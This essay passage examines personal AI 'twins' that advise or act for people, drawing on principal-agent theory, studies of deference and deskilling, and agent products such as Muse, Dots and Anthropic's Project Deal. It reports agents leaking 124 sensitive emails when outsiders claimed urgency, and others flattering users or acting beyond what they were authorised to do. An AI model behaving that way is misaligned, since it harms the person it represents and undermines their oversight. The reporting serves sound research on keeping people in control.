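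OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In this model, a similar limit on the twin would keep e low. Holding e at 0.5 instead of 0.9 would make Ana's results 0.23 worse while the agreement between the twin's aims and hers was still 0.9. It would improve her results only if the real agreement fell below 0.45. The case for such a limit therefore depends on how likely a large, unnoticed drift is, and on how much people value control for its own sake.

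An adviser also gains control when the person it advises is overloaded or rushed. Aghion and Tirole show that a superior who oversees many subordinates puts less effort into checking each proposal, and that she is more likely to rubber-stamp a decision the more urgent it is. If Ana's twin sends her 40 decisions a day, or shows her its draft reply ten minutes before the deadline, its real authority grows even if it knows no more than before. Aghion and Tirole add that a subordinate with different aims might delay a proposal so that the boss has less time to check it, though a boss who suspects this may look at late proposals more closely.

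One advantage of delegating formal authority in the model does not apply to twins. In a firm, subordinates work harder to find good projects when the boss can't overrule them. A twin's effort doesn't depend on having authority, so this is no reason for Ana to let it make decisions.

The model also leaves out things that matter to her. It assumes that she knows a and e, at least until a changes, and that she learns either everything about her options or nothing. It gives no value to her making the decision herself. It also treats her wishes as fixed, but a persuasive twin could bring a back up to 0.9 by changing what she wants, which would count as an improvement in the model.

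### What if the twin is part of Ana?

The discussion so far treats Ana and her twin as two parties. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers gave a reason to question that in *The Extended Mind* (1998). They imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he needs to remember in a notebook. To visit a museum, he looks up the address there, while another visitor, Inga, recalls it from memory. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so it is part of his mind. If Ana's twin is part of her mind in the same way, she isn't handing her decisions to someone else when she relies on it.

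*AI as Part of Self* (Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou, 2026) applies this idea to AI that reasons and recommends, using digital twins as an example of the self expanding beyond the body. The paper argues that safety has to come from the way a person and an AI regulate each other, because treating the AI as an outside agent to be controlled overlooks how deeply it is involved in the person's thinking. Its strongest point is that an AI can shape a decision before conscious deliberation starts. If Ana's twin picks which articles she reads about the new city, it has influenced her before it recommends anything, and her right to reject its recommendations does not undo that influence.

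The framework is untested, as they acknowledge. They suggest mutual information as one measure of how closely a person and an AI are coupled, meaning how much one's decisions reveal about the other's. But mutual information is symmetrical, so it could be just as high if Ana copied the twin as if the twin had learned to anticipate her. That difference is crucial to her authority.

Otto's notebook also differs from a twin because he wrote the entries himself and they stay as he left them. A twin infers things that Ana never wrote, and it usually runs on a company's computers, where an update can change it overnight. Hobbes saw a similar problem with a state's counsellors. He compared them to its memory but warned that, unlike the natural objects people learn from, they often have interests of their own.

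A defender of the extended mind could reply that outsiders also influence brains, with advertising or sedatives, and a brain still belongs to its owner. That is true, but secretly altering someone's brain is a serious wrong. If the twin is part of Ana, a company that changes the twin's advice without asking her is doing something closer to drugging her than to updating an app. So the argument strengthens her claim to control the twin.

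Suppose Ana owned the twin outright and ran it on her own laptop. For Otto's notebook to count as part of his mind, Clark and Chalmers require him to trust it more or less automatically. If Ana trusts her twin in that way, it may count as part of her mind, but she no longer checks what it tells her. If she does check, she is treating it as an adviser again. Gutoreva and colleagues themselves warn that people may hand an AI their authority over what to believe. They could reply that this happens within one mind, as when a habit takes over from judgment, but Ana would still need to know which part of her is deciding.

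### Signs that the person still decides

Ana can keep control of her career while leaving her calendar almost entirely to the twin. Aghion and Tirole distinguish a boss who chooses not to interfere in minor matters from one who approves everything because she knows too little to object. The two can look the same from the outside, but five signs help to tell them apart.

Ana should be able to frame the question herself, by putting it in her own words and adding options, such as asking her current employer for shorter hours. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the subordinate chooses which findings to report. Similarly, if the twin asks whether she would rather start the new job in March or April, she can answer freely without ever having decided to take it.

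Ana also needs reasons she can check. A language model can write a plausible paragraph in favour of almost anything, so an explanation alone is weak evidence. Aghion and Tirole call information hard if the other party can verify it and soft if she can only take it as a suggestion. "You were lonely for most of a year after your last move" is hard if the twin attaches the diary entries, while "you would thrive there" is soft. Even when Ana can't work out the best reply herself, she can use her right to decide by refusing to approve a proposal until the twin has shown, with hard information, that it would not be disastrous.

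To remain the one who decides, a person must be able to refuse without losing much. Aghion and Tirole describe an arrangement in which the subordinate acts first and the boss can reverse the action later, but only at some loss. The boss will then correct only mistakes that do more harm than the reversal would. If the twin has already accepted the job and the employer has turned the other candidates away, Ana can still back out, but she probably won't do so over a slightly low salary.

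How often Ana refuses her twin's suggestions is, by itself, weak evidence of who decides. Aghion and Tirole point out that subordinates may not propose things they expect the boss to reject. A twin that predicts Ana well will seldom suggest anything she would turn down, so a year without a refusal could mean either that she has stopped thinking or that the twin follows her wishes closely. A better test is what she would lose if she refused tomorrow.

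She must still be able to judge without the twin. Experiments would have to test whether people do lose this ability, but the model shows how losing it would affect her. If lack of practice doubled the cost of finding out for herself, from E²/2 to E², her best payoff without the twin would fall from 0.50 to 0.25. She would then put up with a much worse twin, because judging without it would be even worse. She can check her own judgment by writing down her answer and reasons before she looks at the twin's.

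Finally, she has to be able to end the arrangement and manage without the twin. If the company holds her diary and the only record of what the twin has agreed in her name, she needs to be able to take both with her when she cancels.

Ana might sensibly give up one of these powers for a while. If she knows that she agrees to things late at night, she could tell the twin to hold any acceptance until morning. She would be unable to overrule the twin for a few hours, but she made the rule herself, knows what it is for and can cancel it in the morning.

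## Do people hand their judgment over in practice?

In the effort model, Ana checks her twin less as it becomes better informed, because that is her best choice. Real people may behave differently. The evidence about them comes from records of what people leave to chatbots and from experiments in which researchers gave people wrong answers or took the AI away. Almost none of it concerns a twin built from someone's own data.

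### A week of conversations with Claude

The largest record comes from researchers at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and elsewhere. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. To protect users' privacy, AI models did the reading. One model set aside irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Another, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential for three kinds of distortion:

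- In reality distortion, a person comes to believe something false. Ana might ask whether her manager wants her gone, and the AI might confirm it on the strength of two curt emails.
- In value judgment distortion, a person adopts a verdict that does not reflect their own values. Ana might ask whether leaving her sister would be selfish, and simply accept the answer.
- In action distortion, a person does something that does not fit their values, or lets the AI do it for them. Ana might send her sister a message that the AI wrote and that she would never have written.

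The researchers also rated four circumstances that could make distortion more likely: emotional attachment to the AI, dependence on it, personal vulnerability, and authority projection. Authority projection means treating the AI's guidance as superior or final. A mild example is telling the AI "you're the expert on this". In severe cases, people called the AI "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions.

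| What the classifier found | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind: relationships and lifestyle | about 8% |
| The same: health, or society and culture | about 5% each |
| The same: software development | under 1% |
| Signs that a false belief had taken hold | 0.048% |
| Signs of a delegated action that the user regretted | 0.018% |

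Severe cases were rare, at about 1,100 in the whole sample. But about 40 per cent of the conversations were about software, which lowers the overall rates. A personal twin would mostly deal with the topics near the top of the table. Career decisions were the second most common subject, after personal relationships, in conversations with the potential to distort actions.

The AI rarely made things up. When a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, it was usually because the AI had emphatically agreed with what the user already suspected. When it could distort their actions, the AI had usually written a complete message or plan, which the user seemed to adopt with little change. Users mostly asked for this.

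A rating of potential does not show that anyone came to harm. Sharma and colleagues compare it to a doctor's position. A doctor controls the medicines and knows more than the patient, so could override what the patient wants, but many doctors don't. If Ana kept asking "what should I do?", the classifier might rate the conversation as moderate even if she then did what she had intended all along. Most of her values are not in the transcript, so the classifier cannot compare her choice with them.

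The last two rows of the table count signs of actual harm, and the counts are probably too low because the classifier could find harm only if the user revealed it in the same conversation, for example by writing "it wasn't me" about a message the AI had drafted. Someone who regrets such a message a month later may never tell the chatbot. People who have adopted a false belief don't know it is false, and most users in that group continued to believe it. The researchers found no actual cases of value judgment distortion in that week, but a person who has absorbed someone else's values would have little reason to complain.

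Errors by the classifier could push the figures the other way. More than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe". Rare events are also easy to overcount. If the classifier wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes alone would come to 0.05 per cent. I therefore trust the contrast between topics more than any single rate. People also regret messages they wrote themselves, so some of the regret may have little to do with the AI.

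Users seemed to like the risky conversations. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumb up or down, those with moderate or severe potential got a larger share of thumbs up than average. So did those in which the user had apparently adopted a false belief. Conversations with signs that users regretted their actions got a smaller share, presumably because those users already felt the regret. People who rate conversations are not typical users, but the result fits the experiments in which people preferred flattering replies. Training models on such ratings may therefore reward conversations that users would later regret.

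In the same sample, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, even within the riskiest topics. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether the models had changed, the users had changed, or only the kind of user who leaves ratings had changed. They also suggest that a model that remembers a person's values might distort those values less. This is a good argument for a twin, as long as memory does not make the twin more flattering, as happened with some models in the student trial.

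### When the model becomes the authority on the person

An ordinary chatbot can be an authority on employment law or tax, but a twin can also become an authority on the person it represents. Bonagiri and colleagues call this an epistemic authority shift, in which people start to treat the model, rather than the person, as the best source on what that person thinks or feels.

Suppose the twin tells Ana that she dislikes change. It can cite dozens of unhappy diary entries from her last move, while she remembers three or four. She is nervous about the new job, as almost anyone would be, and now takes that as confirmation. If she says she would love to live somewhere new, her sister might reply that people who dislike change often tell themselves that. Once her objections are treated as evidence for the twin's claim, nothing she says about herself can correct it. Bonagiri and colleagues describe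 the same problem for Diego, the patient whose clinic runs a model of him. His therapist may start to treat his disagreement as something the model predicted, when it could be a reason to revise the model.

The twin might be right. People are often wrong about themselves, and a friend who pointed out the same pattern would be helping Ana. But a model can predict behaviour correctly and still misdescribe its cause. Bonagiri and colleagues give the example of a system that correctly predicts missed appointments but attributes them to low motivation, when the patient has no reliable transport. Similarly, Ana's diary may show that she dislikes being alone, not that she dislikes change. The advice would then be different, because a dislike of change counts against every move, while loneliness counts only against moving to a place where she knows nobody. She could also do something about being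 lonely there.

The prediction can also help cause the behavior it predicts. If Ana believes that she dislikes change, she may turn down the job for that reason. Her refusal then goes into her record as further evidence, and the twin makes the same prediction with more confidence next time. Other people's reactions can also make a prediction come true. In another of Bonagiri and colleagues' examples, a clinic's model predicts that Diego will disengage from therapy, so the staff become guarded with him, he trusts them less, and he disengages.

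A self-fulfilling prediction makes a twin look more accurate than it is. Suppose 50 of 100 people in Ana's position would refuse the job without seeing a prediction. A twin that predicts refusal for all 100 would be correct for 50 of them. If reading the prediction makes 15 more people refuse, the twin is correct for 65, even though its predictions haven't changed. Researchers could detect this effect by showing the prediction to only a random half of the group and comparing how often each half refuses. Some people might instead take the job to prove the twin wrong.

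*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (March 2026) describes an experiment that suggests many people reason as if an AI already knew what they would do. The experiment used Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory. In the classic version, a player takes either a closed box alone or both the box and a small sum in plain view. A predictor has already put a large sum in the box if it expected the player to leave the small sum, and nothing if it did not. The choice cannot change what is in the box, but players who trust the predictor may still give up the guaranteed small sum.

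Here the predictor was an AI, and the researchers did not tell the 1,305 participants how reliable it was. More than 40 per cent treated it as an authority on their own behaviour. This multiplied the odds of giving up the guaranteed reward by 3.39, enough to raise the share of people who do so from, say, 20 to 46 per cent. It also cut earnings by between 10.7 and 42.9 per cent. The behaviour is not clearly a mistake, because some philosophers think it is rational to give up the guaranteed reward when the predictor is good, but these participants had no evidence that it was. The experiment did not test whether a prediction about someone's character changes a decision like Ana's.

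### Accepting a wrong answer

Following an adviser that is usually right is sensible, so frequent agreement does not show that people have stopped thinking. Researchers therefore have the adviser give wrong advice and count how many people notice.

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) uses the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's judgment as your own with little scrutiny. It distinguishes this from cognitive offloading, which means handing a tool a specific task, such as a sum. Shaw and Nave ran three experiments with 1,372 people, using puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known of these puzzles, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10p, but it costs 5p.

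In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult GPT-4o whenever they liked. Hidden instructions randomly made the AI give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others. People working alone got 45.8 per cent right. Those with the AI got 71.0 per cent right when it was correct and 31.5 per cent when it was wrong, a conventionally large difference (Cohen's h = 0.81). They consulted it on about half of the questions. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed it 80 per cent of the time. People with the AI were also more confident than those working alone, at 77 against 65 on a 0–100 scale.

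The 80 per cent figure overstates how much people handed over their judgment, because many would have given the AI's wrong answers anyway. The drop of 14 points below the group without AI is a better measure of the harm. With right and wrong advice equally common, people using the AI still got about 51 per cent of these puzzles right, more than people working alone. The rise in confidence is more worrying, because it did not fall significantly when people had received more wrong answers.

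The pattern persisted in the later experiments, even when people had a time limit or when they earned money for correct answers and learned after each question whether they were right. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow bad advice, and those who did better on an intelligence test were less likely to.

Sometimes the best answer is "I don't know." *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, so the AI they used was almost always wrong.

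In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for people who could consult it. In a replication, the figures were 44 and 3 per cent. In a later experiment, when no money was at stake, access to the AI raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100, while the share of correct answers fell from 28 to 10 per cent. When the AI's answer appeared on the screen unasked, people almost never declined to answer.

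Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that having money at stake would make people decline to answer more often, but that AI would weaken this effect. They found no sign of this weakening in any of three experiments. When people gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 for a wrong one, they consulted the AI less and got more answers right. Those with AI still declined to answer far less often than those without it.

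The participants couldn't have known that this AI was bad at film trivia, so trusting it may have been reasonable. Newer models often answered the same questions correctly, except for the hardest. But the result is directly relevant to Ana, who has a week to decide and could ask the employer for another week. "I don't know yet" is a good answer on the second day, and a twin that always has a recommendation ready might make her less likely to give it.

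### After the AI is gone

People who accept an answer may also miss the practice they need to find answers themselves. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. One group could use GPT-5 on the first problems but lost access without warning for the last three, while the other group never had it. Participants could skip any problem.

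| | Solved: AI removed | Solved: never had AI | Effect (d) | Skipped: AI removed | Skipped: never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | −0.45 | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 71% | 77% | −0.20 | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | −0.42 | 8% | 1% |

The first result is probably too large, because the researchers excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, and weak participants with AI could pass that test by copying its answers. In the second experiment, the researchers screened people with a pretest taken without AI. The effect on solving fell by more than half, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant.

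In that second experiment, the 61 per cent who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65 per cent of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent, almost the same as people who never had AI. Participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for answers may have been less motivated. The session took about 15 minutes, and nobody tested them again later. The group without AI had also just practised on the earlier problems, so the group with AI may have missed a chance to improve rather than lost any skill.

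A longer trial in a school supports the same conclusion. Bastani and colleagues gave some of roughly 1,000 pupils unrestricted access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that these pupils did 48 per cent better in practice and 17 per cent worse in a later exam taken without it. A version designed to tutor pupils reduced the harm.

How people use AI seems to affect their skills more than how often they use it. In a logic-puzzle experiment reported in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who requested AI help did worse once that help was removed. But their later ability depended more on how much of the reasoning they had kept doing themselves than on how many times they had asked for help.

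In another experiment, reported in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people played a game better with AI help. When they later played without it, they did not do reliably better or worse than people who had never had any. One group, who had often thought aloud while talking to the AI, did do better later (d = 0.59), but the researchers grouped the participants after the fact, so the result needs repeating. People who had used the AI also rated their own success in the unassisted rounds more highly, though on the whole they had done no better.

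All of these people were solving exercises. The evidence about experienced professionals comes mainly from colonoscopy, in which AI marks possible growths on the doctor's screen. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of endoscopists in Poland. The endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4 per cent of those done without AI afterwards. The study was not randomised, so other changes between the two periods could explain the fall. Sánchez concludes that the evidence does not establish how large or lasting such harm is.

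Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no such loss of skill in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They followed 13 endoscopists in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of procedures before they used AI and in 27.2 per cent after they had stopped. The inexperienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9 to 36.3 per cent, but the rise disappeared once the researchers allowed for differences between the doctors, some of whom did only a few procedures in the last period.

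This study was not randomised either, and it cannot rule out a real loss. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a fall to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. The AI also made no measurable difference to these doctors while they had it, so they may never have come to rely on it. The two studies leave the question open. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review, calls the field evidence contested and contrasts it with a large body of research on earlier technologies that points the other way.

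### When is deference harmless?

Giving up a skill can be worthwhile. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but can still go where they want using GPS. They also treat deference as a problem only if it leads to false beliefs, values that aren't the person's own, or actions that don't fit the person's values. On this view, Ana loses nothing that matters if she forgets how to compare mortgage rates because her twin does it well. The DeepMind trial found that some groups became less comfortable asking other people for advice, but even that could be harmless if the advice would have been poor.

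I think this reply is right about most skills, but a person needs some skills to supervise the machine. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* summarises research showing that automation left pilots' manual flying largely intact but weakened their awareness of the situation and their ability to diagnose failures and decide what to do next. Pilots need those weakened skills when the autopilot fails. For Ana, the equivalent skills would be noticing that the twin has misread her and working out what she wants without it.

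To tell harmless reliance from harmful reliance, researchers would first need to know whether people rely on an adviser less when it is wrong. When Shaw and Nave's participants consulted the AI, they overruled it on 20 per cent of the questions it got wrong and 7 per cent of those it got right, so they were using some judgment, though not much. A test for lost skills would have to take place weeks after people stopped using the AI and cover the skills they need to check its advice, since losing other skills may not matter.

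A decision like Ana's has no correct answer, and a persuasive twin could leave her content with either choice. A trial could ask people to write down what matters to them, then have each person's twin argue for one of two options, chosen at random. People who mostly accept the recommendations that fit what they wrote and reject the rest are using the twin as an adviser, while people who accept its recommendations regardless of fit are in effect letting it decide.

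## What must a person keep when a twin acts for them?

Ana can ignore bad advice from her twin, but if it sends the employer a bad email, the employer may act on it before she finds out. Once a twin can act, her power to overrule it may come too late, so she has to decide beforehand what it may do without her.

### Agents that act and doubles that talk

Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026. According to ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026), the user shares a goal and Muse helps draw up a plan. It then works by itself, opening a browser, filling in forms and negotiating. CNA reported in October that Muse had more than 10 million accounts, a figure that Global News' *Meta's AI strategy focused on Muse growth as legal challenges dent earnings* attributes to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. The figure counts people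 who set up an account, many of whom may never have let Muse negotiate anything.

OpenAI announced Dots three weeks after Muse. A user gives a dot a goal and sets limits on what it may do alone (Fried, 2026, *Meet OpenAI's "dots"*). The dot works in the background on its own cloud computer and contacts the user when it needs attention or more detail. Forlini reports that OpenAI opened Dots to $20 subscribers on 2 December and brought them to the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area the same day. OpenAI calls dots "an extension of you", which is a large claim because the company tests them on booking classes and ordering groceries.

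*OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* (Parvez, 2026) reports that both agents can access a user's emails, logins and calendar. If a dot read Ana's mail, inferred that she wanted to leave her job and wrote to the new employer on that basis, it would be acting as her twin.

Some executives have built systems that closely imitate one person but mostly talk rather than act. Jeremy Allaire runs Circle, which issues a stablecoin, a type of digital currency. The Straits Times' *Sorry, I'm not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026) describes how he trained an AI agent on his podcast interviews, public writing and internal communications. At first it helped him write drafts. He was so impressed that he opened it to his more than 1,000 employees, who can now discuss ideas with it before bringing them to him. Only the agent's audience had changed, but that turned it from an adviser into a proxy. An employee who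 hears it approve a plan might reasonably start work on it.

People sometimes refuse to accept a twin in place of the person. Lou Shipley, who teaches more than 500 students a year at Harvard Business School, offered his double for student meetings, but the students wanted to meet him. They knew they were getting a double and could object, whereas an employer who receives an email from Ana's twin may not know that a twin wrote it.

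### What the twin may do, and whether it may start

Bonagiri and colleagues analyse such systems along five axes: authority, autonomy, access and control, accountability, and availability. Authority (what a twin may do) and autonomy (whether it may start tasks unasked) determine how far it can act as a person's proxy.

Bonagiri and colleagues want each grant of authority to cover a stated purpose. If Maya, the team leader whose twin answers her mail, has let it draft emails, it should need separate permission from her to accept contracts. A general instruction to "deal with my email" could be read as allowing both.

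One way to judge a twin's autonomy is by whether it can set its own subgoals, act without being told to at the time, and change the options open to the person it acts for. Suppose Ana asks her twin to keep an eye on jobs in other cities. The twin sets itself the subgoal of finding out what one of them pays, and writes to the firm. Ana hasn't decided anything, but the firm now thinks she is interested, and her current employer may hear about it.

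A twin with much authority and little autonomy can also cause trouble, because people easily forget powers it rarely uses. Ana might connect her bank account and email in the spring so the twin can book a holiday. When she tells it to "sort out the job thing" in the autumn, it still has access to both.

| | Authority the twin needs | If it starts unasked | Can Ana undo it? | What Ana should decide |
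|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a reply | To suggest | She reads a finished "yes" before she has thought | Yes, she can delete it | What to send, if anything |
| Ask for more pay | To write to the employer in her name | The employer assumes she wants the job | Only partly | Whether to ask, and within what range |
| Accept the offer | To commit her | She has a job she may not want | Perhaps, at a cost | The acceptance itself |

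The request for more pay is the hardest to classify because it could lead the employer to withdraw the offer and suggests that Ana would come for the right sum, even though it looks like haggling over a detail. Even the draft carries some risk. In the film-trivia experiments, people almost never said "I don't know" once an AI's answer had appeared on the screen unasked, and a polished acceptance in Ana's drafts folder could have a similar effect.

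Access and control cover who may inspect, correct, export or shut down the twin, and who else may see what it produces. Bonagiri and colleagues would give Ana enforceable rights over the twin, and reject the idea that either she or the provider should simply own it. Accountability concerns who answers for harm and whether anyone can find out what went wrong.

Availability covers who can get a good twin and who can refuse one without losing work or public services. It also covers scale, because a firm that runs thousands of agents to hire and negotiate has an advantage over applicants who have one each, or none.

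### How Maya's twin misleads her client

Bonagiri and colleagues identify four gaps that arise when a twin acts in someone's name. Suppose a client asks Maya whether the designs can be ready by Friday, and her twin replies yes in her style and under her name.

The source gap is that the client doesn't know whether Maya wrote the message, Maya approved the twin's draft, or the twin sent it alone. The client would probably rely less on the promise if it came from the twin alone.

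The authorisation gap is the difference between what Maya permitted and what she would have endorsed. She let the twin handle scheduling, which includes a Friday deadline. But two of her designers are away this week, so she would have questioned the date. Narrower permissions reduce this gap, but no list of permissions can cover every fact that might have changed her mind.

The interpretation gap arises because the client treats the twin's tone and choices as Maya's. The twin softens her objections, so the client concludes that she has no serious ones. If the twin later learns from the messages it wrote for her, it will represent her as even more agreeable.

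The liability gap appears when the designs arrive late. The client blames Maya because the promise came from her, while the provider points out that the twin learned from her data. Who is to blame is a separate question from whether the promise legally binds her.

Human assistants cause some of the same misunderstandings, but they usually sign their own names, and a client can ask them what Maya actually said. A twin that writes exactly like Maya gives the client no reason to ask, so copying her style more closely widens the source and interpretation gaps. The authorisation gap would narrow if the twin copied her judgment more closely, but that is much harder, since twins have predicted people's answers in new situations rather poorly.

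### Limits and credentials

The simplest protection is a narrow permission with an end date. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, which does not mention Dots, lists four permission levels for connected apps. ChatGPT can ask before doing anything, read without asking, carry out low-risk actions without asking, or carry out every supported action. Actions that may need extra review include sending an email, making a purchase and sharing sensitive information.

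These limits apply to kinds of action, but Ana's risk depends on the content of each message. A limit on sending email can't allow "Could we speak on Tuesday?" and block "I accept." For that, she needs a limit on what the twin may commit her to. Some software, probably another language model, then has to judge whether a message crosses that limit, and it can make mistakes too.

An end date deals with forgotten permissions. If Ana's permission to discuss the job lapsed when the offer did, the twin could not reopen the discussion in the spring. But an end date would not stop the twin from sending a bad email on the second day.

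Who controls the approval settings also matters. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, workplace agents need human approval by default before they change anything, but an agent's author can alter that default. The person who relies on the agent may therefore have no say in when it asks for approval.

Authenticated delegation lets others verify and audit a twin's authority. Bonagiri and colleagues draw here on work on agents by South and colleagues (2025). If Ana's twin carried proof that it acts for her and may discuss only the start date, the employer's system could reject an acceptance from it. This would help with the source gap and, where Ana had written down her limits, with the authorisation gap. It could not show that she would want a particular message sent within those limits.

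A credential does not protect the twin from persuasion either. Cheong, Hua and colleagues explain in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that an agent processes its user's instructions and a stranger's email as input to the same reasoning, and cannot cryptographically verify who its legitimate user is. They cite Shapira and colleagues (2026), who documented agents that disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive personal data after someone other than the owner called the request urgent. In another case, an agent recognised that it should consult its owner before doing what an outsider asked, but complied without doing so. A recruiter who writes "we need a yes by five o'clock" might get one from Ana's twin, even without meaning to trick it.

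### Approval without reading

Ana could insist on approving every message before her twin sends it. This protects her only if she reads the messages, and an experiment suggests that people who approve everything miss a lot.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, recruited 450 people in the US. The participants supplied real personal information, including things they did not want the others in the conversation to know. An agent running on GPT-4o-mini then spoke for them in a simulated group chat, which was either a work meeting or a discussion of a family trip. Some of the agents had access to the private information and let it slip. The researchers compared three arrangements:

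- People who had to approve or edit every message correctly identified privacy leaks 62 per cent of the time.
- People whose approval the agent sought only when a second model had detected something sensitive did so 68 per cent of the time.
- People who could only watch did so 58 per cent of the time.

With about 150 people in each group, the gap between 62 and 68 per cent is about nine people and could easily be chance, so the experiment is weak evidence that fewer requests make people more alert. The more informative result is that people who could stop any message were only slightly better at noticing a leak than people who could stop none (62 per cent against 58 per cent).

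Participants' sense of control also didn't reliably match how much control they had. Those whose agent consulted them only at risky moments felt more in control than those who approved every message. Zhang and colleagues suggest that constant requests tire people and make them feel the system has pushed its responsibility onto them.

Asking only at risky moments works if something identifies those moments. The detector in this experiment raised three false alarms in 2,250 messages, but it missed 61 disclosures, about one in six. Privacy leaks were also fairly easy to detect, because participants had said in advance what they wanted to keep private. Promises Ana would regret would probably be harder to detect, because she can't list them all in advance.

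For the few acts that matter most, the twin could ask for approval in a way that makes her read what she is approving. Before accepting the job, for instance, it could leave the salary and start date blank and send nothing until she had filled them in correctly. This would catch a careless "yes", but it would not help if she had read everything and the twin had persuaded her with a bad argument.

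The twin should also have to ask before taking steps that assume a decision the person hasn't made. Giving notice on Ana's flat and booking a removal van might each seem like household administration. But if the twin does both before asking her about the job, it makes the job harder to turn down.

### Labels, logs and withdrawal

Bonagiri and colleagues want every message, form and transaction to show whether it came from the person, the twin, or the person using the twin's help. Such a label closes most of the source gap and lets the recipient insist on the real person, as Shipley's students did. But an employer who reads "sent by Ana's twin" can't tell whether Ana agrees, and "approved by Ana" means little if she barely read the message. Labels can also reveal private information. Someone who uses a twin because illness has made writing difficult might have to disclose this to every correspondent,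 and Bonagiri and colleagues accept exceptions for privacy and accessibility.

If logs record the twin's instructions, permissions, data sources and model version, Ana can trace afterwards how it came to promise that she would start on 1 March. But somebody has to read the logs, and they may contain as much private material as her diary. They also record that she pressed "approve", whether or not she read the message. Others could then use the logs to blame her for a failure she had little power to prevent, a position that the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

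Ana must be able to pause the twin, narrow its powers or shut it down, which can take more than one step. In ChatGPT, changing an app's permission does not disconnect the app or revoke access already granted, so she would have to take those steps separately. Withdrawing the twin's authority also doesn't recall emails it has already sent, and the employer may keep relying on them until Ana writes to correct them.

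### Would she notice a bad bargain?

A twin can bargain badly even if it respects every limit and labels every message. In December 2025 Anthropic tested whether people would notice. *Project Deal* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a week-long market in which Claude agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees at Anthropic's San Francisco office. Each person had a budget of $100, and Claude first interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy or sell and at what price. The agents then bargained on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Nobody approved or stopped a deal, an arrangement that Anthropic does not recommend for real use.

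Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most advanced model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Participants did not know which model represented them. They exchanged actual goods only for the deals made in one all-Opus market, where agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

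The stronger agents got better terms:

- People with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku.
- When selling the same item, Opus got $2.68 more on average. When buying, it paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12.
- Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65. Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

The participants hardly noticed, rating the fairness of deals by Opus at 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku at 4.06, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance. They had seen the results of all four markets before they answered, a comparison people don't get in ordinary life.

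Some of them may have been right not to mind. They were ranking whole bundles of goods, and might sensibly have preferred a bundle with a book they wanted to one that saved them a few dollars. But this explains the rankings better than it explains the fairness ratings, which were about individual deals.

Instructions made less difference than the model did. Some participants told their agents to bargain hard, while others wanted to seem nice to their colleagues. The aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost all of this came from the higher asking prices they had set in their interviews. Aggressive buyers did not pay significantly less. Ana may therefore gain more from choosing a good opening figure than from telling her twin to be tough.

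She may have little say over which model acts for her. Forlini reports that in November 2026 OpenAI began routing some Dots tasks to models that need less computing power than its best one. This need not make the service worse, because OpenAI has since released cheaper models that it says do better on demanding tasks. But if a weaker model did handle her negotiation, she might well be satisfied with the result.

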